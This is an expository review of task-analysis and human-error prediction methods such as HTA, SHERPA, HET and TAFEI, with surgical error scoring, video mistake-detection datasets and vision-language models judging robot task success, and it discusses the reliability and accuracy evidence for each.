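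$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{CTA}} - \bar{x}_{\text{conventional}}}{s}$$

Across four trials, surgical trainees taught with cognitive task analysis (CTA) scored 2.06 standard deviations higher on technical performance than those taught conventionally (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 2.96). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average CTA trainee did better than about 98 percent of those taught conventionally. The difference in knowledge of the procedure was 1.36 standard deviations (0.67 to 2.05), which puts the average CTA trainee ahead of about 91 percent.

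These very large effects come from a few small trials whose results varied considerably. Edwards and colleagues had some concerns about bias, partly because the trials' protocols were not available. Most of the studies tested people on simulators or models. One involved real patients who needed central lines. It recorded no complications in the CTA group and two in the other group, too few to show that CTA made the procedure safer. In *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, Clark puts the average gain in learning at 45 percent over other task analysis methods. Clark helped run the colonoscopy and shunt studies and is a prominent advocate of CTA, so the independent review is better evidence.

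The trials do show that an analysis can be useful without listing everything a surgeon knows. It only had to add something to conventional teaching, which the omission studies suggest could be much better.

The benefit may depend on what the learner already knows. Two trials that tested only medical students found no significant difference in technical performance. Edwards and colleagues suggest that students need some surgical experience before they can use the extra detail. A trainee who reads "determine needle angle to use" has seen needles go into veins and can connect the reminder to that experience. A robot has no such experience unless its designers provide it through demonstrations, practice or a more detailed analysis.

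## Do analysts agree, and do the errors they predict occur?

A robot needs more detail than a surgical trainee, so it depends more on whoever writes the analysis. If two analysts would give it different subgoals, its goal depends partly on who happened to do the analysis. Few researchers have checked how often analysts differ in this way.

In *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, Annett describes a study by Patrick, Gregov and Halliday (2000), who trained a small group of students in the main features of HTA and then asked them to analyse either painting a door or making a cup of tea. The researchers scored the analyses on 13 criteria. The students did badly, especially at building an adequate hierarchy. A second study with more training produced better analyses, though these still had problems. Most students know how to make tea, so the difficulty was probably with the method.

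Professional analysts also leave out parts of the method. Ainsworth and Marshall (1998) surveyed 30 task analyses from the defence industry and found that only half stated a stop rule. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a branch is short because failure there hardly matters or because the analyst ran out of time. A third of the analyses had no diagrams, and only a minority reported what the analysts recommended and how they reached those recommendations. The most insightful analyses came from the people with the most human factors experience.

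Neither study compared two competent analysts' independent descriptions of the same task. Patrick and colleagues marked students on how well they applied the method, so two students could get full marks with different subgoals. Annett admits that tests of whether an analysis led to the right recommendations are "rarely, if ever, reported", and suggests that the best evidence for HTA may be that people have kept using it for 30 years. This is weak evidence, and Stanton and Baber, in *Error by design*, reject popularity as a standard for such methods, since analysts may choose a method just because they know it.

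Research on job analysis, which employers use to describe jobs, is more encouraging. Dierdorff and Wilson, in *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability*, pooled 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies. Raters agreed more about specific tasks than about broad work activities, which suits HTA. However, raters in these studies typically judge how often a task comes up or how important it is, whereas HTA analysts have to decide what the tasks are. Some disagreement may also reflect real differences in how people do the same job.

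### Predicting mistakes with SHERPA and HET

Researchers have tested error prediction more thoroughly, because they can compare the predictions with the mistakes people make. In *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, Harris, Stanton and colleagues applied SHERPA to an airliner landing on autopilot. They started from an HTA with about 22 subtasks, and analysts went through SHERPA's error modes for each step, much as in the earlier example of adding milk to tea.

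One step is turning a knob to set the airspeed. This step belongs to the action class, which has ten error modes. The credible ones here include turning the knob the wrong way and turning the wrong knob. A pilot who enters the speed with the heading knob may cause the autopilot to steer to that number as a heading, which takes the plane off its descent path. The pilot can recover immediately, but the analysis rates the error as highly critical and suggests clearer labels and more space between the knobs.

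Harris and colleagues also surveyed 46 pilots who flew this aircraft, and 78 percent said that they had turned the heading knob when they meant to set the speed. The SHERPA table correctly included this error but rated its probability as medium, a rating meant for errors that have happened once or twice. The researchers tested only whether analysts could identify errors, partly because the aviation industry is sceptical of any method for calculating their probability. This is a problem for Annett's *p* × *c* stop rule, which requires an estimate of the same probability.

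The Human Error Template (HET) is a simpler method for cockpits, which Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting pilot error*, compared with SHERPA and two others. The analyst doesn't classify the steps, and instead applies the same twelve error modes to each one. For operation 3.1 in the tea analysis, pouring boiled water over the teabag, they might produce this:

| HET error mode | Pouring boiled water |
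|---|---|
| Fails to carry out the step | The person never pours the water |
| Leaves the step incomplete | The phone rings and the person stops halfway |
| Wrong direction | The spout points past the cup, and the water hits the counter |
| Wrong task | The person switches the kettle on again |
| Repeats the step | The person pours again into a full cup |
| Wrong object | The water goes into the sugar bowl |
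| Too early | The water hasn't boiled |
| Too late | The water has gone lukewarm |
| Too much | The cup overflows, or has no room for milk |
| Too little | The bag sticks out of the water |
| Misreads information | The person assumes that a kettle that is off has boiled |
| Other | Steam scalds the person's hand |

The analyst keeps the credible errors and rates how likely and how critical each one is. If an error is rated high on both, that part of the design fails. The table contains several errors that the tea HTA doesn't mention, including the scald. Analysts using the table can also disagree without noticing. If a cup is left half full because the phone rang, one analyst might record it under "incomplete" and another under "too little", and somebody comparing their tables might count one error as two.

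### Finding unwanted transitions with TAFEI

With SHERPA and HET, an analyst looks for ways that each action could go wrong. Task Analysis for Error Identification (TAFEI) combines the HTA with a diagram of the states that a device can be in. Stanton and Baber, in *Validating TAFEI*, explain how the analyst then fills in a matrix of the transitions between those states. A transition is legal if it brings the person closer to the goal, and illegal if the device allows it but the person wouldn't want it. The others are impossible. For a basic kettle, the matrix might look like this:

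| From ↓ to → | Empty | Filled | Switched on | Boiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Empty** | | Legal | Illegal: heats with no water | Impossible |
| **Filled** | Illegal: cold water in the cup | | Legal | Impossible |
| **Switched on** | Illegal: poured before boiling | Illegal: switched off early | | Legal |
| **Boiled** | Legal | Illegal: left to go cold | Illegal: boiled twice | |

The designer then tries to make the illegal transitions impossible. For example, a kettle that cannot heat without water removes the illegal transition in the top row. Two analysts who agree on the states fill in the same 12 cells, so they have less room to disagree than if they listed whatever came to mind.

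TAFEI can only find errors that change the states in the diagram. Pouring boiling water over your hand takes the kettle from "boiled" to "empty", just as filling the cup does. To catch this error, the analyst would have to include the cup and the person in the states, and the matrix grows with the square of the number of states. Stanton and Baber also note that their examples involve separate steps, typically with one person using one device. Keeping a cup level on the way to the table is continuous, so it doesn't fit this pattern.

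### How accurate are the predictions?

To score these methods, researchers compare the predicted errors with the observed ones. A hit is a predicted error that occurred, a miss is an error that nobody predicted, a false alarm is a prediction that didn't come true, and a correct rejection is a possible error that the analyst didn't predict and that didn't occur. The sensitivity index is the average of the hit rate and one minus the false-alarm rate:

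$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}} + \left(1 - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{false alarms} + \text{correct rejections}}\right)\right]$$

The tea HTA has ten operations, so HET gives 120 possible errors. Suppose an analyst predicts 30 of them, and observers then see 20 errors, 15 of which were on the analyst's list. The hit rate is 15/20, or 0.75. The analyst's other 15 predictions were false alarms, out of 100 possible errors that did not occur, so the false-alarm rate is 0.15, and the index is 0.80.

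That is a high score for an analyst who was wrong about half of their predictions. It is high because most possible errors never happen, and the analyst gets credit for not predicting them. If the taxonomy included another 120 far-fetched errors that nobody predicted or made, the same predictions would score 0.84. The scale also effectively starts at 0.5, the score for predicting every error or none.

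#### Vending machines

Stanton and Baber's students predicted the errors people would make when buying a 24p chocolate bar from a vending machine with a 50p coin. The researchers compared these predictions with the errors in 75 purchases they had secretly watched. All the students attended a lecture on human error, and some also had an hour's training in SHERPA or TAFEI. On the first attempt, the TAFEI group correctly predicted an average of 4.3 error types, compared with 2.8 for students taught neither method. The SHERPA group correctly predicted more error types than the TAFEI group but had about ten times as many false alarms (15.4 compared with 1.5).

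The structured methods therefore beat unaided judgement, but part of their advantage may have come from the finished HTA, which only the SHERPA and TAFEI groups worked from. If the HTA helped, that would support the use of task analysis, but the study can't separate its effect from that of the error methods.

Over three trials, students using SHERPA had average sensitivity scores of 0.76, 0.74 and 0.73, so practice didn't help. Students using TAFEI improved from predicting 39 percent of the observed error types to predicting 49 percent. (These percentages assume 11 types, but the paper also gives the number as nine, which would make them 48 and 60 percent.) This improvement isn't impressive, because the TAFEI students analysed the same machine every time and could see the observed errors after each attempt.

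The researchers also checked consistency by correlating the students' scores from one trial to the next. The correlations were moderate at best, ranging from 0.32 to 0.65 for SHERPA and from 0.36 to 0.67 for TAFEI. They measure only how consistently the students who scored higher on one trial also scored higher on the next. A student could correctly predict five errors one week and five different ones the next, and get the same score.

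Whether false alarms matter depends on how a designer uses the list. Harris and colleagues argue that safety-critical industries should accept more false alarms in exchange for more hits, which makes sense when an engineer is reviewing a design on paper. But if an assistant that prompts people watches for 15 mistakes that nobody makes, a noisy sensor can trigger an unnecessary prompt for each of them. COACH was already prompting users who had finished washing to use the soap.

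#### Ticket machines

Experts seem to do better than students. *Human error identification techniques applied to public technology* (Baber and Stanton, 1996) compared predictions with more than 300 transactions at ticket machines on the London Underground. Nine of the 12 error types predicted using SHERPA occurred, as did all ten predicted using TAFEI. *Rewritable Routines in Human Interaction with Public Technology* (Baber and Stanton) reports that TAFEI predicted 80 percent of the observed errors. Many users treated every machine as though it gave change, and some tried to pay before choosing a ticket, perhaps because other vending machines work that way.

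Only two analysts took part, and Baber and Stanton had invented TAFEI, so the study is closer to a demonstration of what the method can do than a test of what a typical designer would get from it. Watching people was also very effective, with observers seeing 90 percent of the error types within the first 20 transactions and no new types after 75. Prediction took far less time and doesn't require a working machine. But for something as common as making tea, a designer could watch 20 people and save prediction for errors too rare or dangerous to wait for.

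#### Flight decks

For the flight-deck study, Harris and colleagues trained eight graduate engineers, who each used SHERPA twice, four weeks apart. The average sensitivity was 0.68 the first time and 0.71 the second. The engineers differed considerably. In the first round, one predicted 38 of the errors that had occurred and another predicted 83.

When the researchers pooled the predictions, at least one engineer had predicted 52 of the 57 types of error that pilots reported. With four false alarms and 179 correct rejections, the sensitivity was:

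$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{52}{57} + \left(1 - \frac{4}{183}\right)\right] \approx 0.95$$

The individual and pooled scores can't be based on the same count, so comparing them is not good evidence for hiring several analysts. One engineer alone made 86 false alarms in the first round, so a pool that includes everyone's predictions should have at least 86, not four. The individual scores are also based on about 104 observed errors rather than 57. Pooling can't reduce the number of hits, but these figures don't show how many false alarms it adds.

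Another weakness of the survey of pilots is that the researchers based many of its questions on the same HTA they gave the engineers. If the HTA left out part of the landing, both the predictions and the survey were likely to miss errors there, although pilots could add errors of their own.

Stanton, Salmon and colleagues compared four methods using 37 students and the same kind of landing task. HET's predictions were the most accurate. Pooling predictions from several analysts and methods was more accurate than using SHERPA or either of the other two methods alone, but no better than using HET. A short list of error types that suits the task may therefore be more useful than a larger team with longer lists. However, HET's developers ran this test, and they had designed the method specifically for cockpits.

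In the vending-machine and SHERPA flight-deck studies, every analyst started from an HTA that the researchers had written. Agreement between analysts was moderate, and it would probably be lower in practice, because each analyst would also have to break down the task, which Patrick's students found very difficult.

#### Whole systems

Some safety specialists think that focusing on individual mistakes is too narrow. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a 2021 review, argues for studying how whole systems fail, including the equipment, management and rules around the person. This approach makes sense for care robots, since a missed dose may have more to do with a rota than with anybody's memory. But analysts who take this wider view don't seem to agree with each other any more than those who study individual mistakes.

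Hulme and Stanton, in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, had 30 expert analysts spend a total of 180 hours applying three such methods. Agreement was weak to moderate for all three, though significantly better for STAMP-CAST. Inexperience might explain low agreement among the students, but it can't easily explain it among experts. Salmon, in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, lists the lack of evidence on reliability and validity among the field's long-standing problems.

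Pooling analysts' results may help here too. In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, individuals using the Net-HARMS method did poorly against an expert analysis, but their combined results were significantly better. Two of the researchers produced the expert analysis, so the study measured agreement with them, not whether the risks were real. McCormack, Read and Hulme, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, found that the STPA method performed best of four, but each method had only one analyst, so the result may reflect the analyst rather than the method.

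### Counting errors in surgery

Surgeons use task analysis to score real performances. In observational clinical human reliability analysis (OCHRA), a trained rater watches a video of an operation and records each error against the step where it happened. Muthukumarasamy, Zino and colleagues set out ten error modes based on SHERPA in *Development of Surgical Error Reduction System (SERS) for Laparoscopic Appendectomy* (2022). Six are procedural: omitting a step, only partly completing it, repeating it, adding a step, substituting another step, or working out of order. The other four are errors of execution, in which the surgeon does something too much, too little, in the wrong direction or place, or to the wrong object.

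The two groups call for different remedies. A surgeon who forgets a step may need a checklist, while one who pulls too hard needs practice or a better instrument.

Tang and Cuschieri (2020) report in *Objective assessment of surgical operative performance by observational clinical human reliability analysis* that researchers had used the method on 719 operations and found 7,869 errors with consequences, about 11 per operation. Tang and Cuschieri found only 26 studies in two decades, which they attribute to the amount of labour involved. Boal, Reali and colleagues (2025) needed 181 hours to annotate 110 hours of video for *Association of skill and errors with outcomes in robotic rectal cancer surgery*.

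#### Do raters see the same errors?

Boal and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on agreement. Two trained raters independently annotated 11 videos, and the researchers calculated how often they had marked the same error:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{errors both raters marked and agreed on}}{\text{those errors} + \text{errors one rater missed or they disagreed on}}$$

The median agreement between raters was 35 percent. If two raters each find ten errors in an operation and five are the same, they agree on five of 15 errors, or 33 percent, which is close to that median. Both raters found ten errors, so comparing only their totals would suggest that they agreed completely.

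Many studies compare only the analysts' scores. In *The application of objective clinical human reliability analysis (OCHRA)*, two reviewers scored basic robotic surgery skills, and their error scores had a correlation of 0.93. This is useful for ranking trainees, but it doesn't show that the reviewers would have given a trainee the same advice or stopped a robot at the same moment.

After Boal's raters discussed their thresholds and aligned their annotations, median agreement rose to 90 percent. Much of the earlier disagreement was therefore avoidable. But the results compare agreement on the same 11 videos before and after, so some of the gain may come from the raters settling those particular cases. A fairer test would use operations the raters had not discussed.

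#### Which errors, and do they matter?

Studies also differ greatly in the kinds of error they report. In Boal's operations, about 92 percent of errors were in execution, mostly moving in the wrong direction or using too much force. In *Assessment of Safety and Errors in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, which covers gallbladder operations in Veracruz, Mexico, raters found 705 errors in 3,180 steps, and 97 to 99 percent were procedural, mainly repeated or additional steps.

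The two studies covered different operations and surgeons, which could account for part of this gap. The raters may also have classified similar events differently. If a surgeon fails to grip some tissue and tries again, one rater could record too little force and another a repeated step. The classification affects the remedy. An engineer who used the data to decide what a surgical assistant should watch for would build very different systems from the two studies.

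Evidence that the errors harm patients is mixed. Boal and colleagues found that major errors were significantly associated with complications, but only three major errors occurred in 30 operations, and the researchers tested many associations. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*, a 2023 review, describes one study that found no significant relation between the number of errors and complications, and another that found more blood loss in operations with more errors. Raters can apparently learn to agree on errors even when it isn't yet known which ones are worth preventing.

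#### Building agreement into the analysis

European and American surgical societies now have a joint procedure for turning a task analysis into a rating tool. *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* (Campioni-Norman, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) starts with an HTA by two to four experts. Researchers then interview a larger group, usually more than 15 surgeons, about the decisions, errors and skills involved in each step. The surgeons vote on whether each step is mandatory, optional or prohibited, and vote again until at least 70 percent agree or they reach the maximum number of rounds. Later stages include a wider survey, a trial of the tool and training with videos that experts have already scored.

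The "optional" category would also suit matters of taste at home, such as whether to add sugar. With a 70 percent threshold, a step can be labeled mandatory even if three surgeons in ten disagree. The framework also separates a surgeon's technique from the quality of the result, as Annett would want, so a trainee could get credit for a good result even if the rater would have used a different technique.

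This is a sensible way to avoid relying on one analyst, but it is slow. The suggested times for the stages add up to well over a year, whereas SNAP's engineer coded a factory task in about six hours. Few families could get 15 experts to vote on a household task such as making tea. A household might more realistically have two people analyse the task separately, compare their lists, and ask the person who will drink the tea to settle the differences.

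### Do lists of human mistakes fit robots?

SHERPA's modes come from research on people, who get distracted and forget things. Robots fail for other reasons, but the failures can look much the same. Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024), in *AHA*, list seven ways that a robot arm can fail when it handles objects. All seven have a rough equivalent among the ten surgical error modes:

| Robot failure | Closest surgical error mode |
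|---|---|
| The gripper fails to grasp the object | Step partially completed |
| The object slips out of the gripper | Too little force |
| The gripper goes to the wrong position | Wrong point in space |
| The gripper rotates incorrectly | Wrong orientation |
| The gripper doesn't rotate when it should | Step not done |
| The robot acts in the wrong order | Step out of sequence |
| The robot handles the wrong object | Wrong object |

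The lists match this well because they describe what an observer sees without specifying its cause. An evaluator could use the surgical error modes to mark where a robot went wrong making tea, and compare the robot with a person doing the same job.

The match is much worse for causes. Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field*, studied ground robots in military and search-and-rescue work. They separated human failures from physical ones, which they divided into failures of effectors (the parts that move the robot or act on objects), sensors, control systems, power and communications. The robots broke down every 6 to 20 hours on average. Those machines are two decades old, so the rate is weak evidence about current robots, but a household robot can still lose power while holding a kettle. An analyst using HET would class this as "incomplete", the same category as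 the person who stopped to answer the phone, although a reminder would help only the person.

Robots can also fail socially. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish technical failures from interaction failures, which include breaking social norms. A robot that reaches across somebody's face to put down a well-made cup of tea makes no error under the tea HTA. An analyst could force this into the "wrong direction" or "other" category, but neither category would prompt them to think of it.

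The part of SHERPA that transfers least well to robots is the judgement about which errors are credible, because analysts rely partly on their experience of being human. Hardly anyone would keep pouring while boiling water ran across the counter, so an analyst might rule that error out, but a robot that has lost sight of the cup could make it. Trials of the robot itself would be a better guide. Twenty ticket purchases revealed most of the ways that people went wrong, and people don't change much from one month to the next, but an update to a robot's software can introduce mistakes that none of the earlier trials contained.

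## Can a machine tell whether a step was done correctly?

A list of possible mistakes only helps an assistant that can detect them. In the CogWatch trial, a person did this job by pressing a button for each action. Suppose a camera replaces that person and shows someone tilting a kettle over a cup. The assistant must work out which step this is, since the user might be making tea or just warming the cup. It must also decide whether the step is over or the user has only paused. Then it must judge whether the user did the step properly, which depends on whether the cup holds a teabag and has room for milk.

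Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026), in *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, built a checker with three modules. Each is a version of the same vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and answers in text. The modules compare video filmed from a cook's point of view with the written recipe. The first takes five seconds of video and picks the matching instruction, or answers that the action isn't in the recipe or that nothing has finished yet. If nothing has finished, it gets another five seconds. The second marks when the action started and ended, and the third labels it as correct or as a particular kind of departure from the recipe.

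Two of the scores below use F1, which penalises both false detections and missed ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{true detections}}{2 \times \text{true detections} + \text{false detections} + \text{misses}}$$

A detection of an action's timing counts as true only if the predicted and annotated intervals overlap for at least half of the total time they cover together.

| Judgement | Score overall | Score when the earlier modules were right |
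|---|---|---|
| Which step is it, if any has finished? (accuracy) | 88.9% | – |
| When did it start and end? (F1) | 85.0% | 96.9% |
| Was it done properly? (average F1 over four labels) | 66.6% | 73.3% |

An early mistake badly affects later judgements, because if the first module confuses two steps, the third compares the action with the wrong instruction. The effect was greatest for slips, which are failures that someone has to repair, such as pouring water into the wrong bowl. Feldman and colleagues also trained a single model to make all three judgements. It correctly identified 11 of the 19 slips in the test videos, compared with six for the chain of modules, though nine of its 20 slip labels were wrong.

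Skipped steps are hard to judge because nothing happens on camera. An assistant can point out that the milk hasn't gone in yet, but the person may still be about to add it. Feldman and colleagues therefore wait until the video ends to decide whether a step was skipped, and CogWatch likewise waited until the end to mention a missing ingredient.

In their system, a step is finished when the action ends, even if it failed. For Annett, by contrast, feedback is a sign that the goal has been met. If the subgoal is "the water has boiled and the kettle is off", steam and the click of the switch largely show both whether the step is over and whether it worked. This is another advantage of writing goals as states.

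### What counts as a mistake in the training videos?

Checkers learn from recordings in which annotators have marked the steps and mistakes. Bacharidis and Argyros (2025), in *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities*, review the main collections, including these four:

| Dataset | Recordings used for mistakes | Mistakes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly101 (2022) | 362 of people assembling toy cars | Mainly missing or out-of-order steps |
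| CaptainCook4D (2023) | 384 of people cooking 24 recipes | Seven kinds, including wrong technique, timing, temperature and amount |
| Ego-Exo4D (2024) | 628 of people doing six activities | Missing steps and steps that don't belong |
| EgoPER (2024) | 386 of people making five recipes | Omissions, additions, modifications, slips and corrections |

The two cooking datasets cover both which steps people did and how well they did them, but they classify mistakes differently. Stirring with a knife instead of a spoon is a "modification" in EgoPER but would probably be a technique error in CaptainCook4D. The labels are also based on the recipe rather than on what the cook wants. Feldman and colleagues give sweetening tea with sugar instead of honey as an example of a modification, so an assistant that learned from such labels might correct someone who prefers sugar.

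Some labels are unreliable. In *Post-Training VLMs for Video Mistake Detection*, Spurio, Zatsarynna and colleagues (2026) found the CaptainCook4D annotations so noisy that they corrected the descriptions by hand to ensure each labeled mistake actually departed from its instruction.

Two other datasets are closer to what an assistant needs. In HoloAssist, one person did a task while an instructor watched the video feed and spoke up when necessary, and annotators marked each intervention. The instructor's decision about when to speak is roughly the one a prompting system has to make. IndustReal links mistakes to the state of a half-built toy car, which is close to an HTA description of the job, but its 84 recordings contain only 38 errors.

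### Learning the order of steps

A task graph is a diagram of which steps can follow which, much like an HTA plan. Software can learn one from recordings of people who did the task correctly, as Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVIA*, show. Suppose that one person boils the kettle and then puts a teabag in the cup, and another does the reverse. PROVIA first draws these as two branches. It then considers merging the ends of the branches, because everybody pours the water next. To decide, it compares how well one shared set of next-step probabilities explains the recordings with how well two separate sets do:

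$$\Delta = \log E(n_1 + n_2) - \log E(n_1) - \log E(n_2)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the counts of what people did next from each point, and *E* is the probability of those counts, averaged over all the next-step probabilities that might have produced them. If Δ is above zero, PROVIA merges the two points.

The learned graphs were almost straight lines, with an average of 1.01 to 1.18 possible next steps at each point. CaptainCook4D has only about four flawless recordings per recipe, too few to show which steps people can safely swap. An analyst who knows the recipe can mark those steps "in either order" in a few seconds.

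The graphs also did little to help find mistakes. When Wen and colleagues removed the model's estimate of its place in the graph, its ability to rank mistakes hardly changed, and on CaptainCook4D it improved slightly. Removing its record of what the person had done did more harm. PROVIA keeps this record separate from the progress it accepts, so if someone pours the water into the sugar bowl, it can record the pouring without moving on to the next stage.

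*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a general vision-language model. The model did no better with a full graph of the procedure than with a plain numbered list, and spelling out the dependencies between steps tended to confuse it.

### How many mistakes do checkers catch?

Accuracy is misleading here because most steps are done correctly. In Feldman's test videos, 621 of the 694 actions were correct, so a checker that approved everything would be right 89 percent of the time. Before training, the model's accuracy was 88.7 percent, but its F1, averaged over mistakes and correct actions, was only 8.9 percent. The trained single model reached 97.8 percent accuracy and an F1 of 84.1 percent.

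This is an impressive result under favourable conditions. EgoPER's mistakes are scripted, and the researchers used 148 flawed videos of the same five recipes to train the model and choose its final version. Those videos therefore probably included mistakes very similar to the ones in the test.

Mistakes are much harder to detect in new recipes. Spurio and colleagues showed models a clip of a single step and asked whether it contained a mistake. On recipes absent from the training videos, their best model had an F1 for mistakes of 48.0 percent on EgoPER and 35.5 percent on CaptainCook4D. On CaptainCook4D, it caught 80 of 100 mistakes, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 270 of the 459 correct clips. Before training, the same model had classified every clip as correct.

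Larger models can do without task-specific training. The best one that Ozsoy and colleagues tried watched whole EgoPER videos with no examples to learn from. Its F1 of 41.0 percent was slightly higher than the 39.0 percent of the best trained system in their comparison. On CaptainCook4D it managed only 17.9 percent. (These studies average F1 in different ways, so their scores aren't directly comparable.)

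A live assistant also has to limit its false alarms. With a target of one false alarm per ten minutes of correct work, PROVIA caught 15 percent of the mistakes in CaptainCook4D and 3 percent of those in HoloAssist. With a target of one per minute, it caught 84 percent in CaptainCook4D, but a rule that only counted steps, without looking at the video, caught 83 percent. Nearly a third of the steps in that test contain mistakes, so frequent alarms will catch many of them by chance. PROVIA is tiny by current standards, and larger models may well do better, but they should have to beat the same rule.

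Earlier tests had no such safeguard. In one popular format, each video ends at the first mistake and the checker has to label its own segments. Wen and colleagues point out that a program can get a perfect score by always reporting two events at fixed times and calling the second a mistake.

People check steps better than the models they have been compared with, but they are far from perfect. *EgoErrorVQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave people and models a video clip, a written procedure and a list of error types, and asked which error, if any, had occurred in a given step. People had an F1 of 73.1 percent, with a recall of only 65.5 percent, while the best model, GPT-4o, had an F1 of 20.8 percent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the gap is probably smaller now. The human score will probably remain useful as a benchmark for longer.

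Models can now judge written procedures nearly as well as people do. In *How2Everything* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators 83.0 percent of the time on whether a procedure contained a critical failure, while individual annotators agreed with their colleagues 84.7 to 88.5 percent of the time. Models may therefore struggle with video more because they misread what happened than because they misunderstand the instructions. The annotators agreed much less about where the first failure was, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.307 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

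### Vision-language models as judges of robots

Robot developers increasingly ask vision-language models whether an attempt succeeded, and some train robots on the answers. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of these models as judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes a judge passes and the share of failures it catches, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77. The test left out the largest commercial models of 2026, so better judges probably exist.

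The judges scored highest when an object's new position showed the outcome. One scored 0.95 on a set of real-robot tasks with staged failures. In assembly tasks, where a peg may stop just short of its hole, none scored above 0.60.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the second-best judge, and found that it erred in the robots' favor. In one video, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. In another, grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera angle but were plainly on the table from two others, and the model still judged the attempt a success.

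Specialist training doesn't seem to solve this. *Guardian*, a detector built to find robot failures, does well on its own test sets. It recognised 91 percent of successful executions and 76 percent of failed ones (*Guardian*, 2025). But across FailBench's sources, its balanced accuracy was only 0.63, about the same as that of the general model its developers started from.

*RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern. Its judge had a balanced accuracy of 95.2 percent on a familiar type of robot. On robots and laboratories that were new to the judge, its AUROC (the probability that it scores a random success above a random failure) was 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 of the same model without the extra training.

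The mix of successes and failures in a test can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. One specialist judge, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6 percent on a test in which about 80 percent of the attempts were failures. On a balanced set, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

Other systems estimate how much of a task a robot has completed. FailBench doesn't test them, but Navasardyan and colleagues argue that a progress score still depends on recognising success. FailBench's results on partly finished work are not encouraging. In one set of attempts, the best judge scored only 0.73, even though the failed attempts had got just a quarter or half of the way through the task, approximately.

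### What happens when an assistant combines ten checks?

Small error rates add up over a task. Suppose a checker judges each of ten steps correctly 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that the whole record is right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

To get the whole record of a ten-step task right 95 percent of the time, the checker would have to judge each step correctly about 99.5 percent of the time. False alarms also build up over steps. If *Guardian*'s 9 percent false-alarm rate applied to each of the ten steps, a robot that made no mistakes would still set off at least one false alarm 61 percent of the time.

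The table shows how this changes under other assumptions. In every row, a single look by the camera is right 95 percent of the time on average.

| How the checker works | Chance that the whole record is right |
|---|---|
| One look per step, with independent mistakes | 60% |
| One look per step, with all the mistakes in one session out of ten | 90% |
| Three independent looks per step, with a majority vote | 93% |
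| Three looks per step that always share the same mistakes | 60% |
| Direct sensors for five steps (99.9% reliable), one look at the rest | 77% |

In the second row, the checker makes no mistakes in nine sessions, but in the tenth the person's back blocks the camera and the checker has to guess. Records from that session are nearly useless, but an assistant may be able to tell that its view is blocked and ask for help. Errors in Feldman's chain of modules are correlated in a more harmful way, because one wrong judgement causes the next, which also lowers the average.

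Combining several judgments of the same attempt helps only if their errors have different causes. Navasardyan and colleagues took a majority vote of their three best models. The vote reached a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone. It would have reached roughly 0.83 if the models' errors had been independent, but the models often misjudged the same videos. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B were both wrong on 27 percent of the attempts that at least one of them misjudged, about twice the share expected by chance.

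Cropping the video to the area that decided the outcome helped about as much as the vote. In that test, a model chose the area, but a task analysis could also specify it. For the step of pouring water over the teabag, the checker should look at the rim of the cup.

### From taps to comfort

A direct sensor is useful only if the subgoal is defined by something it can measure. A flow switch on the pipe can show whether a tap is off, regardless of the camera footage. The peg that stops short of its hole might also be easier to check with a different sensor. Four of FailBench's sources recorded force or sound, but the judges had only the video and the instruction.

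No ordinary household sensor shows that hands are clean. SNAP's handwashing model infers cleanliness from the steps. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, warn against this kind of inference because a robot can complete every motion of washing a cup and still leave it dirty, so cleanliness needs its own observable test. A laboratory could swab the cup or the hands, but few people would accept that as a routine.

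Food safety is partly measurable. A probe thermometer can show that the middle of a chicken breast has reached 74 °C, the temperature US guidance sets for poultry, but not whether somebody cut the salad on the same board. A camera is a doubtful substitute for the thermometer. In unfamiliar recipes, Spurio's model caught 31 of 32 measuring mistakes but only 2 of 6 temperature mistakes. It caught 10 of 11 temperature mistakes in familiar recipes, but the samples are so small that the difference could be luck.

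The obvious way to check whether someone is comfortable is to ask them. But some people can't answer easily, and others will give a polite answer, as the CogWatch patients may have done. A designer could make the goal "the person says that they are comfortable", which is easy to verify but isn't quite the intended goal.

### Working out what the person is trying to do

Even with a perfect record of the steps, an assistant can misjudge them if it is wrong about the person's goal. Someone who makes tea without milk may have forgotten the milk or may have decided on black tea. To infer which, the assistant can assume that people usually reach their goals without wasting much effort.

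Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, turn this assumption into a model called GenEA. For a goal *R*, the probability of a plan π falls as its cost *C* rises:

$$\Pr(\pi \mid R) \propto e^{-\kappa C(\pi)}$$

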